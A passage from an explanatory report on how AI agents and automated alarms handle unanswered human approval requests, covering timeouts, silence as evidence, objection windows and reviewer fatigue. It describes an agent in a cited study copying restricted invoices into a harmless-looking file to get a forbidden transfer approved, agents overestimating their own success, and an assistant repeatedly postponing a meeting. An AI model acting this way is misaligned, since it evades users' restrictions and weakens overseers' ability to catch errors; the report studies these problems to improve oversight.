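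The value of extra time depends on what the monitor will do if nobody answers. The backup cooling unit from the previous section would move the deadline from minute 75 to minute 195. Those two hours save only about £15 if the monitor will send the courier anyway when time runs out, but about £2,200 if it will hold, because holding is a much worse fallback than sending the courier.

The model's second lemma gives the general rule that an interim action is worthwhile if it reduces the expected cost of waiting by more than the action itself costs. When costs rise exponentially, the action helps most at intermediate reply rates, because a person who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time and one who hardly ever answers won't use it.

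By the third lemma, no fixed number of interim actions is right for every situation. Each postponement of a meeting annoys people more than the last, so the replacement system penalized later ones more heavily and prohibited a fourth. Unlike the original assistant, which postponed a meeting almost 50 times, it could also calculate that one long delay was better than a series of short ones.

### The destruction request

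The same calculation favours waiting when the request is to destroy stock. Suppose 5% of the stock that the monitor marks as spoiled is good. Destroying £40,000 of stock without an answer then has an expected cost of £2,000, while keeping it locked away until the morning costs £200. Destruction would be cheaper only if the chance of error were below 0.5%.

So the monitor should send the courier on an alarm that is wrong 30% of the time, but shouldn't destroy stock on a reading that is wrong 5% of the time. A policy of acting only when the system is at least 90% confident would get both decisions wrong, because the system would destroy the stock and not send the courier.

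### Weaknesses of the calculation

Adding up costs in pounds hides who bears them. The assistant that kept postponing a meeting correctly applied a rule it had learned from its user, but inconvenienced everyone else. The group's answer was to count costs to the whole team, but a total can still look good when one person gains and another loses. Suppose another hospital had to throw away some of its medicines to make room for the £40,000 of stock. Sending the van might still cost less overall, but that hospital would have good reason to object if nobody had asked it first.

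The formula also treats each request as if it were the only one. A person with six open requests will answer each more slowly, as Scerri and colleagues acknowledge. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* shows that no method of ranking questions can be optimal if it evaluates each task separately. Its policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other by competing for the person's attention. In 864 synthetic cases, the policy cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. The simulations use the person's true rate of availability, which a real operator would have to estimate.

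An expected cost averages a rare disaster over many uneventful days, which is reasonable if the organisation can absorb the disaster and carry on. If it can't, the chance of avoiding disaster for the whole period matters more. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up payoffs. An action with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe looks safe when taken once, but if the system takes it 1,000 times, the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only 37%.

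The same figure means that a clean record is weak evidence, because more than a third of systems with that flaw would complete 1,000 actions without an accident. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that people can observe whether a catastrophe occurred, but not its true probability. Its agent therefore learns from a mentor's answers, asking for help when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. That is a sensible rule for when to ask, but the mentor in the model always answers, so the rule doesn't settle what to do when no answer comes.

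All of these calculations depend on inputs that may be guesses. The group estimated that waiting without limit for a user away from the department would score about minus 60 million for a small meeting, compared with 15 for acting at once. That is far more damage than a small meeting could do. The number comes from assuming that the cost of waiting grows exponentially, which the paper justifies partly because it makes the mathematics cleaner. This assumption matters because if the cost grew linearly, with the same constant reply rate, the model would never recommend a timer.

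The group also varied the weights in its planning program. Small changes had little effect near the values it was using but changed the plan dramatically elsewhere. Anyone who uses the formula should try several plausible values for each input, as with the pharmacist's reply times above. If the recommended default stays the same, a rough guess is good enough.

When the reply times are unknown, a cruder rule at least limits the damage. It comes from a puzzle about a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last and must choose each day between renting skis and buying them. The skier can rent until the total rent roughly equals the purchase price, and then buy. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) explains that this never costs more than about twice what the skier would have paid knowing the season's length.

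In the £10-a-minute example, the rule would make the system wait 50 minutes if acting alone would be £500 worse than a person's decision. With the reply times assumed there, this costs about £338 on average, compared with £300 for waiting without limit. The extra £38 protects against the possibility that the person never replies. But the rule only works when the cost of waiting rises steadily, so it would fail badly in the courier example, where waiting costs nothing at first and then £40,000 all at once.

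### An agent's opinion of its own judgement

An agent's own estimate of whether its action will succeed deserves particular suspicion. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate whether code changes written by the same underlying model would work. On 100 software tasks, agents using GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but 35% of the changes succeeded. With Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the gap may now be different.

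An error of that size can reverse the decision. Suppose a failed action costs £1,000, waiting for the person costs £300 on average, and the person would always choose correctly. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 77% expects to lose £230 by acting alone, so it acts at once. If its real chance is 22%, the expected loss is £780, and it should have waited.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but every model overestimated its chance of success, so a better decision rule wouldn't fix the problem. Some, including several Claude Sonnet models, learned to turn down more contracts after failing and earned more as a result, while others hardly changed.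 Shaikh reaches a compatible conclusion by proving that the accuracy of a model's confidence limits the extra loss from a badly timed handover.

Some methods partly correct agents' overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a statistical correction to the ordinary estimates worked better. Hathidara (2026) trained an agent on whether its attempts eventually succeeded (*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*). This cut its average calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to below 0.12.

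Both results are limited in the same way, because correcting the average doesn't mean that the agent can tell which of its actions will fail. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the ordinary reviewers would have rated a change that worked above one that didn't only 51% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Hathidara's agent learned to recognise the tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An operator would therefore do better to set Q_A for each type of request from records of past outcomes, and to ignore the agent's confidence in a particular case unless tests have shown that it is informative.

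### Prohibitions that override the calculation

Scerri and colleagues also let users forbid or require particular actions or situations. The planning program first ruled out anything forbidden, then tried to satisfy the requirements, and only then looked for the highest expected value. Some users forbade their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required the assistant to ask them in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at the time of a meeting and knew they would answer.

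A prohibition also rules out earlier actions that have any chance of leading to a forbidden situation. Suppose the invented hospital forbids the monitor from destroying medicine without a pharmacist's approval. The monitor then can't move suspect stock to a waste bin that a contractor empties at 06:00, because the pharmacist might not answer before then. The paper proves that this method works, but only for consequences that the program's model includes, so a monitor that hadn't been told about the contractor could still use the bin.

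These prohibitions are useful because they don't depend on Q_A. If the monitor estimated its chance of wrongly destroying good stock at 0.3% when it was really 5%, destroying the stock would appear to cost £120, compared with £200 for keeping it. A prohibition would prevent that mistake. If the monitor really were almost perfect, forbidding it to act alone would cost the hospital at most £200 a night.

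Forbidding the courier would be much more expensive. In this example, a rule that the monitor may never spend money without approval would cost the hospital an extra £2,249 per alarm on average.

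## What an unanswered request tells the system

So far, the invented pharmacist has always answered eventually, and only the delay has been uncertain. Real requests sometimes reach nobody, or reach someone who has a reason not to reply. The timer runs out the same way in every case, but the best response depends on why no reply came.

### Reasons for silence

The table applies six common causes to the invented courier request.

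| Cause | In the example | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Message not delivered | The pharmacist's phone has no signal | Waiting longer is useless, but another channel may work |
| Message not seen | The pharmacist is asleep and the phone is on silent | A louder alert may work |
| Busy | The pharmacist is dealing with another emergency | An answer may come too late, so somebody else should be asked |
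| Still thinking | The pharmacist is checking the temperature log | An answer is probably on its way |
| Unwilling | The pharmacist doesn't want to be responsible for the decision | Reminders are unlikely to help |
| Incapacitated | The pharmacist has collapsed | Somebody else must decide, and the pharmacist needs help |

Only a pharmacist who is thinking or unwilling has necessarily considered the courier at all, and either may have doubts about it.

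*Inability to get up after falling* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year and found most of these causes. In 141 falls, the person was alone, couldn't get up and had a call alarm, but in 113 of those falls they didn't use it. One man's pendant had stopped working after a power cut. Another person had left theirs on the bedside table. Somebody else was wearing an alarm but feared ending up in hospital, and one confused woman wrongly thought she had set hers off. A call centre that heard nothing could not have told these people apart from each other or from someone who hadn't fallen.

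### Estimating whether anybody is there

Suppose that 90% of the monitor's requests reach someone who replies in 30 minutes on average, and 10% reach nobody. After t minutes of silence, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(nobody there) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9e^(−t/30))

The 0.1 represents requests that reach nobody and so are never answered. The other term represents people who will reply but haven't yet, and it shrinks every minute.

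| Minutes of silence | Chance that nobody is there | Reply rate per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 23% | 2.6% |
| 60 | 45% | 1.8% |
| 120 | 86% | 0.5% |

After an hour without an answer to the monitor's request, it is almost as likely that no reply is coming as that the reply is slow. This is evidence only about the pharmacist. The alarm still has a 70% chance of being real, because the refrigerator's condition didn't affect whether the pharmacist replied.

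The falling reply rate gives the system a reason to stop waiting. In the earlier example, delay cost £10 a minute, the person's decision was worth £500 more than the system's own, and the best policy was to wait without limit. If one request in ten reaches nobody, the system should instead act after about 54 minutes.

Unreachable people also make holding more expensive in the courier example. The chance of hearing nothing by minute 75 rises from 8% to 17%, which raises the average cost of asking and holding from £2,684 to about £5,200. The cost of proceeding at minute 75 rises from £435 to £451.

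The 90:10 split is invented, but real replies can follow a similar pattern. Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, gave people smartwatches that raised alarms at random times and asked them to cancel each one as fast as possible. Half the cancellations came within 2.9 seconds. If reply times had followed an exponential distribution with that median, fewer than one alarm in a million would have gone unanswered for a minute, but six of about 410 did. The study had too few of these cases to explain them, but they show why an operator shouldn't estimate the chance of a very long silence from the typical reply time.

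### Why not objecting is different from approving

Silence is evidence about a person's opinion only if people with one opinion tend to answer sooner than people with the other. Suppose 70% of pharmacists would approve the courier if they considered the request, and 30% would refuse. If both groups take equally long to reply, then after an hour of silence there is still a 70% chance that the pharmacist would approve.

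Silence may even be evidence that the person would refuse. Approving can take one tap, while refusing may require a check or an explanation. If pharmacists who would approve took 15 minutes on average and those who would refuse took an hour, then after an hour of silence there would be a 90% chance that the pharmacist would refuse.

With an objection window, silence is some evidence of approval, because people who are content have no reason to reply. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people see the notice. Suppose 30% of recipients would object if they saw it, and every objector who sees it replies in time. If half of all recipients see the notice, the chance that a silent person would have objected falls from 30% to 18%. If only one in ten sees it, the chance falls to 28%, so silence is almost no evidence of approval. The law may sometimes hold people to their silence, whether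 or not they would have objected.

### Watches and phones that call for help

Silence is the best reason to act when the emergency itself would stop the person from answering. If Apple's Crash Detection detects what seems to be a severe car crash, the phone or watch sounds an alarm for 10 seconds. If the owner doesn't respond, the device starts a louder 30-second countdown, then calls emergency services with a recorded message and its location.

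After a hard fall, Apple's Fall Detection also checks whether the wearer is moving. If so, the watch waits for a response and doesn't call automatically. It starts a 30-second countdown only if the wearer has been still for about a minute.

Silence can be strong evidence, as the study by Hup and colleagues shows. They tested a cancellation period for watches that detect cardiac arrest, and estimated that healthy wearers would cancel 98.3% of vibrating alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6% within 20. Someone in cardiac arrest would cancel none, so an alarm left uncancelled for 20 seconds is about 250 times as likely from a person in cardiac arrest as from a healthy one.

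Most of the calls could still be false, because cardiac arrest is rare. Hup and colleagues calculate that one existing detection method would raise 511 false alarms per wearer per year, and that a 20-second cancellation period would reduce this to about two. At that rate, if one wearer in 1,000 had a cardiac arrest each year, fewer than one automatic call in 2,000 would be real.

False calls may happen more than twice a year. The 25 people analysed in the study expected the alarms and could earn a bonus for speed, and the study included no tests at night. A healthy sleeper may lie still and miss the alarm, just as a person in cardiac arrest would.

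A longer countdown would prevent more false calls but delay real ones. Hup and colleagues cite evidence that each minute of delay before the first defibrillator shock reduces the chance of survival by 6%, so ten extra seconds would reduce it by about 1%. They recommend 10 to 20 seconds, and argue that the 35 seconds Google's researchers proposed would lead to more deaths while preventing few additional false calls.

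Waiting for a yes would often fail the people who most need help. Fleming and Brayne's participants had 38 falls after which they lay on the floor for over an hour despite having an alarm. In 37 of those falls, the person hadn't used the alarm. An automatic call also brings in another person, who can ask questions and send the ambulance back, so it is much closer to escalation than to an irreversible action such as destroying medicine.

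### False calls from ski areas

The same design worked badly on ski slopes after Apple introduced Crash Detection in 2022, because phones and watches registered skiers' falls as car crashes. *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* (Eastman) reports that the emergency centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November 2022, 338 in December and 524 in January 2023. According to The Colorado Sun, 71 came from the county's four ski areas in one December weekend, and none involved an emergency. Dispatchers in nearby Grand County received 20 to 30 a day from their slopes.

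The software treated silence as a sign of injury, but uninjured skiers were usually silent too, many because they didn't know their phone had sounded an alarm. If 80% of uninjured skiers missed the countdown, silence would be only 1.25 times as likely from an injured skier as from an uninjured one, compared with 250 times in the smartwatch study.

Dispatchers couldn't safely ignore the calls. Even if one call in 50 were real, 71 calls in a row would have a 24% chance of all being false alarms. When a skier didn't answer a return call, Summit County had ski patrollers check the location. The Colorado Sun notes that emergency calls are handled in order of arrival, so a false one could delay help for someone else. The centre's interim director told Eastman that the volume was starting to desensitise her staff.

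Some false calls wasted money or dispatchers' time. iPhone in Canada's *iPhone 14 Crash Detection Also Triggering False Emergency Calls in Canada* describes a helicopter search in British Columbia that cost about $10,000 and found the snowmobiler unharmed. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* reports an official's estimate that staff in Cook County, Minnesota, where only one dispatcher works at a time, had spent nearly 30 hours on false calls. The system protects the phone's owner, but its mistakes mostly burden dispatchers, taxpayers and other callers.

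Apple adjusted the detection software in iOS 16.1.2, and in iOS 16.2 it gave users a way to report false alarms. iMore's *iPhone 14's hapless Crash Detection feature tweaked in new iOS update* reports further changes in iOS 16.3.1. After an early update, Summit County's sheriff told The Colorado Sun that the number of calls hadn't changed.

Apple also lengthened the countdown. Its earlier instructions describe a 10-second alert followed by a 10-second countdown. The current version gives the owner 40 seconds in all, up from 20. The extra time helps an owner who is slow to find the phone, but not one who never notices the alarm.

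False calls continue in 2026, although the recent figures come from rural fire departments and can't show whether the ski areas have improved. HeadTopics' *iPhone crash detection feature causes false alarm surge* reports that a department in Manitoba, Canada, received four crash alerts in 2024, eight in 2025 and 12 so far in 2026, of which four were real. The department no longer sends a full team to these alerts. In Colorado, Salaz's *Rist Canyon Volunteer Fire Department Warns of False Automated 911 Alerts* puts the ratio at about five false alarms for every real emergency. False alarms often happen when a driver leaves a phone on the roof of the car and drives away.

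Both departments still value the feature. In Manitoba, firefighters alerted by an iPhone were already on their way to a burning two-lorry crash when somebody rang to report it. A one-in-three or one-in-six chance of a real crash can easily justify sending a small crew.

### An assistant that withdrew its offer

Some systems treat silence as a reason not to act. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a software assistant from Microsoft Research that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high.

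If the user ignored the question, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it waited depended on the estimated probability that the user wanted help, though Horvitz gives no formula. LookOut also stayed longer if it heard signs of thinking, such as "hmmm". Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who notices when somebody is too busy to reply.

This was a sensible reading of silence, because the user had just opened an email and was probably at the computer. Suppose LookOut initially estimated a 50% chance that the user wanted the calendar, and that 90% of users who wanted it would answer, compared with 40% of those who didn't. If the user didn't answer, that chance would fall to 14%. Withdrawing did little harm, since the user could still click an icon to get the same help.

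LookOut asked only when it wasn't confident enough to act. A system in that position needs a new reason to act when the time limit passes. After a crash, silence is evidence that someone may be injured. In the courier example, the deadline has arrived and waiting longer would cause serious problems. LookOut had neither reason, so opening the calendar anyway would have made no sense.

### When one fault causes both the alarm and the silence

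The calculations so far assume that a real emergency doesn't affect whether the request gets through. That assumption fails if a power cut stops both the refrigerator in the example and the router the monitor uses to contact the pharmacist.

Suppose this happens in 20% of real refrigerator failures and never in false alarms, and that the pharmacist otherwise replies in 30 minutes on average. The chance of no answer by minute 75 is then 8% for a false alarm and 27% for a real failure, so silence raises the chance that the failure is real from 70% to 88%. An operator who measured reply times only during false alarms and routine tests would badly underestimate how often real emergencies go unanswered.

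A shared fault can also make silence evidence against a real failure. If a network fault cuts off the temperature sensor, the monitor may raise a false alarm but be unable to send its request. Suppose the fault blocks the request in 20% of false alarms but never in real failures. Silence at minute 75 then lowers the chance of a real failure from 70% to 42%. Sending the courier would still be worthwhile, since it needs only a 1.5% chance of a real failure, but a more expensive action might not be.

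The fault that keeps a request from getting through may also block the default action. A monitor that can't reach the pharmacist may be unable to book a courier either, even if the hospital has carefully chosen to proceed on timeout. Apple's devices have the same weakness, because an automatic emergency call needs a mobile, Wi-Fi or satellite connection. The hospital would need something that works without the network, such as a siren that a night porter can hear.

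A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main system. Global News' *Manitoba mayors say 911 outage shows need for contingency plan* reports that a construction crew cut a fibre cable in 2026 and stopped emergency calls across Manitoba outside Winnipeg for about two hours. The telephone company's backup systems also had problems, but it wasn't clear whether the cut cable caused them. Dispatchers in the city of Brandon could have mistaken the outage for a lack of calls, but separate software showed them who was trying to call, and they rang most people back within minutes.

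Repeated requests can also go unanswered for the same reason. The skier on the slopes missed both the countdown and the dispatcher's return call because their phone was deep in a pocket, so the second silence added little evidence of an injury. Similarly, five messages to a pharmacist's dead phone give the system no more information than one.

### Receipts, presence and half-typed answers

A delivery receipt can rule out a lost request as the cause of silence. Suppose that, of every 100 requests, six never arrive, four arrive on the phone of someone who won't see them, and 12 reach someone who will see them but hasn't answered after an hour. After an hour of silence, the chance that nobody will see the request is 45% without a receipt and 25% with one.

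But a receipt shows only that a device has the message. KCAW's *Dropped cell phone triggers emergency alert on Kruzof Island* (2026) describes a cell phone alert that reported a crash on an Alaskan island. Calls to the phone went to voicemail, so a rescue team travelled there by boat. They found the phone on a trail, where its owner had dropped it while riding a four-wheeler. The alert gave the phone's location accurately, but the owner was elsewhere and unharmed. A missing receipt can also mislead, because the message may have arrived even though the confirmation didn't.

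Presence signals, such as an "online" status or recent movement, are some evidence of whether a person could answer. If the hypothetical pharmacist is online and hasn't replied, they are more likely to be busy or unwilling than asleep, so the monitor should try somebody else sooner. But these signals can mislead. An online status may come from a laptop somebody left open, and a person with a head injury may move without understanding the alert on their wrist.

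A partly typed answer is better evidence that a reply is coming, and a system that ignores it may discard what the person has written. Users of the coding assistant Cursor complained in *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions* that it had timed out while they were still thinking. A system could allow a few more minutes after each keystroke if the deadline permits, but it shouldn't wait indefinitely, because people abandon drafts.

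The words in a draft are even less reliable. If the hypothetical pharmacist has typed only "No" by minute 75, the finished message might be "No, it's a false alarm" or "No problem, send it".

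## Setting the time limit and deciding whom to ask next

Five minutes is a common time limit. The Electric Elves assistants used it, and so does Agno's email example. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample program from a company that makes workflow software, cancels a risky action if nobody approves it within five minutes. The hypothetical pharmacist would miss that limit 85% of the time. A better limit is based on the deadline and on records of how long people take to reply.

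### Working back from the deadline

The latest time to start an action is the moment it stops being useful minus the time it takes. In the invented refrigerator example, if the medicines would spoil at minute 120 and the courier needs 45 minutes to drive to the other site and unload, the van must leave by minute 75.

With 75 minutes available, two and a half times the pharmacist's average reply time of 30 minutes, 8.2% of requests still go unanswered. Half the replies arrive within 21 minutes and 90% within 69, but it takes about 90 minutes for 95% to arrive.

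The operator should calculate these percentiles separately for different hours and channels. Suppose the pharmacist takes an average of 10 minutes to answer by day and 50 at night, and alarms are equally common in both periods. The overall average is still 30 minutes, but 22% of night requests remain unanswered after 75 minutes, compared with about one in 1,800 by day.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, tells operators to log when the system notified a reviewer and when the reviewer responded. Those logs are misleading if they leave out requests that nobody answered in time. If the monitor had been running with a five-minute limit and discarding later replies, the replies it kept would have averaged 2.4 minutes, and the operator might conclude that five minutes was plenty. Small samples are also risky, because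 the slowest of 20 replies has a 36% chance of being faster than the true 95th percentile.

The time limit may need to leave room for a second attempt in case the default action fails. If one courier booking in 20 falls through and the monitor waits until minute 75 to book, a failed booking leaves no time to try another firm. This would cost the hospital an average of £115 per alarm in unanswered cases alone. Setting the limit at minute 65 would leave ten minutes for a second attempt and cost only about £6 more. If the harm from delay grows steadily, the best limit may be much earlier than the deadline, and the operator can use the waiting rule to find it.

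### Asking a second person

Suppose the monitor pages a second pharmacist at minute 30 if the first hasn't answered, and both take 30 minutes to reply on average. At minute 75, the chance that the first pharmacist still hasn't answered is 8.2%. For the second, who has had only 45 minutes, it is 22%. If the two are silent for unrelated reasons, the chance that neither has answered is 8.2% × 22%, or 1.8%.

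| When the monitor pages the second pharmacist | Share of alarms in which it does so | No answer by minute 75 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | 0.7% |
| Minute 15 | 61% | 1.1% |
| Minute 30 | 37% | 1.8% |
| Minute 45 | 22% | 3.0% |
| Minute 60 | 14% | 5.0% |
| Never | 0% | 8.2% |

Whether paging a second pharmacist at minute 30 is worth the lost sleep depends on what the monitor will do at minute 75 if no one has answered. If it will hold, paging saves about £1,760 per alarm, or nearly £4,800 for each time it disturbs the second pharmacist. If it will send the courier anyway, paging saves about £11 per alarm, or £31 per disturbance.

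If both pharmacists use the same paging system, paging the second doesn't help when the system is down. Suppose the system is down for 5% of alarms. Paging a second pharmacist then cuts unanswered requests from 12.8% to 6.7%, and paging more people can't bring the figure below 5%. Phoning the second pharmacist on a landline instead would cut unanswered requests to 2.9%.

Each pharmacist may also leave the request to the other. If both became half as likely to answer in any given minute once the second page went out, the chance of no answer would return to 8.2%, and the monitor would have woken someone without making an answer more likely. The second message should therefore say that the first pharmacist hasn't replied and that the recipient is now responsible for the decision.

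If nobody responds in time, AWS's usual fallback is to block the operation. That suits the destruction request but not the courier.

### What the request should show

Anyone who opens a request needs to see what will happen if they don't answer, how long they have, what each choice would do, and how to get more time. If the invented alarm went off at 01:10, and the hospital had set the limit at minute 65, the message could read:

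> Refrigerator 2 may have failed. Should I pay £600 for a courier to move the stock? If nobody answers by 02:15, I will send one. YES sends the courier now. NO leaves the stock where it is, and £40,000 of medicine will spoil at 03:10 if the failure is real. WAIT gives you until 02:25, the latest time a courier can help.

The message gives clock times because phones sometimes deliver messages late. A pharmacist who read "You have 65 minutes" half an hour after the monitor sent it would have only 35 minutes left. The remaining time should also be visible from the start. One coding assistant in 2026 hid its countdown for the first 40 seconds.

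Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the contents of a request matter. Their 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an AI agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a harmless-looking file, then asks to send that file to the auditor.

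| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

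Most of the improvement came from giving the volunteers more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from the log was small enough to be due to chance. The volunteers found both fuller displays much more demanding than the short description.

People can miss a problem even when they open the right screen. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page containing evidence of an error overlooked that evidence because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a new display design helped people find an agent's errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

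A request should also state whether the action is reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making consequences and reversibility clearer. It also warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness rather than what people want.

### Pausing the clock and sending reminders

The clock should pause only if the delay won't cause harm. The hypothetical monitor can pause it for the destruction request, because the stock is locked away, but not for the courier request, because the refrigerator would keep warming and the real deadline would pass. If a request isn't urgent, the clock should also stop outside working hours. Otherwise, a two-hour objection window could open at 17:30 on a Friday and close before anybody returns.

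Temporal's time limits keep running through software disruptions, which is right for the courier because the medicine can warm up while a server is down. But if the page where people can object is down for 20 minutes of a 30-minute objection window, they have only ten minutes to object. The system should then add the lost 20 minutes unless the action has a real deadline.

Reminders should interrupt people only when an answer could still change the outcome. If a loud phone call at minute 30 doubled the hypothetical pharmacist's chance of answering in each later minute, the share of requests left unanswered would fall to 1.8%, the same as with a second pharmacist. A call at minute 74 would leave no time to check the temperature log. The destruction request needs no reminder overnight.

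### Experiments on approval and objection

Researchers who study pilots and drone operators call an approval requirement "management by consent" and an objection window "management by exception".

Pilots generally prefer automation that acts only with their consent. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, they most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards automation that acts unless they object when they were short of time, had a high workload or were doing a less critical task.

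Being asked for consent did not always give pilots real control. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each scenario, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the problem and so didn't stop the proposed action, especially under time pressure. Among the automation problems, they were most likely to miss those where the automation did more than they expected.

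Olson describes a similar failure in a simulator study of a system that automatically loaded instructions into the aircraft's computers. Pilots using it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one.

Olson and Sarter's experiment shows that approval can fail, but not whether an objection window would have been better or worse. Ruff and colleagues compared the two directly, with operators who each supervised up to four drones. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that approval produced the best performance and situational awareness in the first study, but that a later study found no difference.

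Cummings and Mitchell also ran an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. In one version, the drones armed and fired their weapons automatically, but the operator could veto each action through an on-screen box for up to 30 seconds beforehand. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, report that this version performed best on several measures but destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often.

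An operator who looked only at average performance would have chosen the version with the most serious mistakes. But with 12 participants, the experiment gives only a rough idea of how often such mistakes happen. It also doesn't compare objection with approval, because no drone proposed an attack and waited for approval. In the other three versions, the operator gave the commands to arm and fire.

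People who supervise AI agents seem to rely less on approving actions and more on objecting to them as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents that operated websites, using four approaches. The plan-based approaches were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they didn't improve people's success at stopping such actions as much once the actions were visible. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch during an objection window what they missed in the plan.

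### Time to notice and time to judge

An objection window has to be long enough for a person to notice the message and decide whether to object. The smartwatch wearers in the study by Hup and colleagues usually cancelled alarms within seconds, but they had nothing to decide. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who were already looking at the request took a median of 33.2 seconds to decide when the display was organised around consequences, so a 30-second window would have closed before most of them decided.

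Real emergencies can take longer to understand. Olson describes how the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, in 1995 mistakenly told the aircraft's computer to fly to a point behind them. They took almost a minute to realise they were nearly 180 degrees off course, and the aircraft later hit a mountain.

A longer time limit doesn't help people who answer without thinking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

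Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most such requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Still, most approved a command they should have refused, and giving them an hour to answer would probably have changed little.

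Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, though plans probably also contain more to disagree with.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who didn't work in software. One group of 34 approved or refused each of the 18 actions in an AI assistant's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The group spent about 142 seconds on the task, or roughly eight seconds per action, and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. They may have approved some of these deliberately, since 88% allowed one that was a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

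Asking less often did not make people more careful. Another group in the same study first wrote rules about what the assistant could do alone, which reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. This group approved 67% of the requests they saw for actions beyond the assistant's instructions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every request. The comparison is imperfect because people's own rules determined which requests they saw.

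Operators should therefore measure separately how long people take to open a request and how long they then take to decide. Suppose 95% of people open a request within 20 minutes, and 95% of those decide within another five. A 25-minute window is long enough for at least 90% of people. If the operator adds information to the request, people will probably take longer to decide, and the window may need to be longer.

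### Several requests at once

An objection window that is long enough for one request may be too short for six. Suppose an AI system announces six changes to customers' orders at 09:00, each with a ten-minute objection window, and an employee needs three minutes to check each change. When the windows close at 09:10, the employee has checked only three changes, and the other three take effect without a full check.

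Requests that arrive at random times cause the same problem. In the table, the employee checks requests one at a time in order of arrival, including those whose time limits have passed. Checking times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three minutes.

| Requests per hour | Share of the employee's time spent checking | Average time to an answer | No answer within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
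| 5 | 25% | 4 minutes | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 19% |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 43% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 72% |

An employee who spends only half their time on checks still misses almost one response window in five. A manager who looked only at the workload might give them more requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that most developers found supervising AI agents demanding even when their workload fell, and advises managers to count supervision as work.

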